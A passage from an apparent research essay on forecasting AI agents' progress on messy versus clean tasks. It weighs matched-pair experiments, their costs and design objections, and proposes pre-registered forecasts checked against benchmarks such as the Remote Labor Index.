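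| Month 8, then no model reaches 50% by month 36 | 8, more than 30, unknown | A stall on messy tasks |
| Months 0, 6, 12 | 0, 0, 0 | Neither gap |

Constant lags would support the view that Kwa and colleagues' finding of similar trends extends to messier work. A forecaster could then add eight months to the clean trend. Growing lags would support Naam's view that the gap is widening. In the second row, each 20-point gain takes 10 months on messy tasks and six on clean ones.

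Shrinking lags would suggest that the methods behind progress on clean tasks carry over to messy ones, as Rein thinks they may, or that developers have started training for messy work. A general speed-up wouldn't explain the shrinking lags, because progress on clean tasks is steady in the table.

A stall in progress on messy tasks would suggest that they depend on some ability current methods aren't improving, though researchers would first have to check that people can do the remaining tasks. If progress on messy tasks didn't lag, the performance gaps in earlier studies would probably have come from differences between the clean and messy tasks other than messiness.

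With 784 independent tasks of each type, the change in lag has a standard error of 0.8 to 1.4 months in the first three rows, if we ignore gaps between model releases. That is precise enough to distinguish those rows using a three-month threshold. A measured increase in lag of exactly three months would be inconclusive, because its confidence interval would span the threshold.

Reporting results for each messy feature separately would help explain a growing lag. If the lag grew when researchers removed the agent's tests but not when they made the goal vague, the likely cause would be the agent's reliance on quick feedback. If it grew only when the messy versions also took people much longer, those versions might just contain more work.

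Lags could also grow because messiness affects some tasks more than others. In a set of 100 incomplete coding tasks that Pu and colleagues selected for variety, agents always failed 31, had mixed results on 34 and reliably filled the gap on 35. Models could quickly reach 30% success on a set like this by solving the unaffected tasks, then take much longer to reach 70%. Progress would be slower for someone who needs the work done, but that wouldn't show that models were improving more slowly at every messy task.

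### Objections to the design

Messiness that researchers add to a task may differ from natural messiness. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their generated summaries with issues that people had written vaguely. The human-written issues contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, shows another difference: users push back on the agent's work in nearly half of turns. An agent might handle a missing detail well and still struggle with a user who keeps changing the request.

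Natural messy tasks usually have no clean version, which is why Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't use them. Researchers could create one after a real project is finished by writing the instructions the team wishes it had received. They would then give some agents those instructions and others the original request and files. The new instructions could reveal too much of the solution, so someone who hasn't seen the result should check them.

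Cost is a harder problem. With 137 pairs and three people attempting each version, researchers need 822 human attempts. If each attempt takes eight hours, the total is 6,576 hours, or 2.6 times the total in Kwa and colleagues' study. If each takes a month of working time (167 hours), the total is about 137,000 hours, which would cost nearly $14 million at $100 an hour. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be difficult to extend METR's benchmark even to tasks longer than about 30 hours.

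The lag depends only on models' success rates, so researchers could have people attempt only a random sample of the pairs. That would lower the cost, but month-long projects would still be expensive to build and grade, and a research decision that takes a year to prove right or wrong would still take at least a year to test. A test of tasks lasting a day or two would not rule out a rate gap on much longer work.

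The result might also not apply to models trained by later methods. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for asking useful questions. The model got better at asking questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and databases. If developers train models this way on a large scale, a lag that had been growing for years could shrink within one model generation. The test would still describe past progress correctly, but forecasters would have to repeat it when training methods change.

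### Forecasts as a cheaper check

An easier approach is to see which view better predicts messy outcomes that somebody will measure anyway, such as the share of freelance projects that clients would accept or of code changes that maintainers would merge. Each side would publish a formula for predicting a new model's messy scores from its clean scores before the clean scores are known. Neither side could then choose a benchmark or scale to suit its view after seeing the results.

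For example, suppose that messy tasks passed 30% in month 8 and clean tasks have just reached 70% in month 12. If the lag stays constant at eight months, messy tasks should reach 70% in month 20. If the lags grow as in the table, messy tasks should be at about 54% that month. On a benchmark with 240 projects, like the Remote Labor Index, the standard error is about three percentage points, so one result could clearly favour one of the forecasts.

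The Remote Labor Index also shows why people should register forecasts early. In hindsight, it is easy to choose the extrapolation rule and the score that suit one's argument. In the Center for AI Safety's results, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. Extending that trend by four months gives 22% if it is linear in percentage points, 31% if it is linear in log-odds, or 36% if the score keeps multiplying at the same rate. The best score in Scale Labs' ranking is 21.25%, for Claude Opus 5.5, close to the lowest of these figures. The newer Fable 5.2 is not among that ranking's leaders, but Hinchcliffe cites a score of 41.3% for it from Anthropic's comparisons, well above all three.

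These forecasts can't replace matched pairs. A change in the agent's tools or budget can raise scores on messy tasks even if the model hasn't improved, and a formula can predict well for the wrong reason. Several correct predictions in a row, across different kinds of work, would be better evidence than one. The forecasts would cost very little, since other people already pay for the tasks and the grading.
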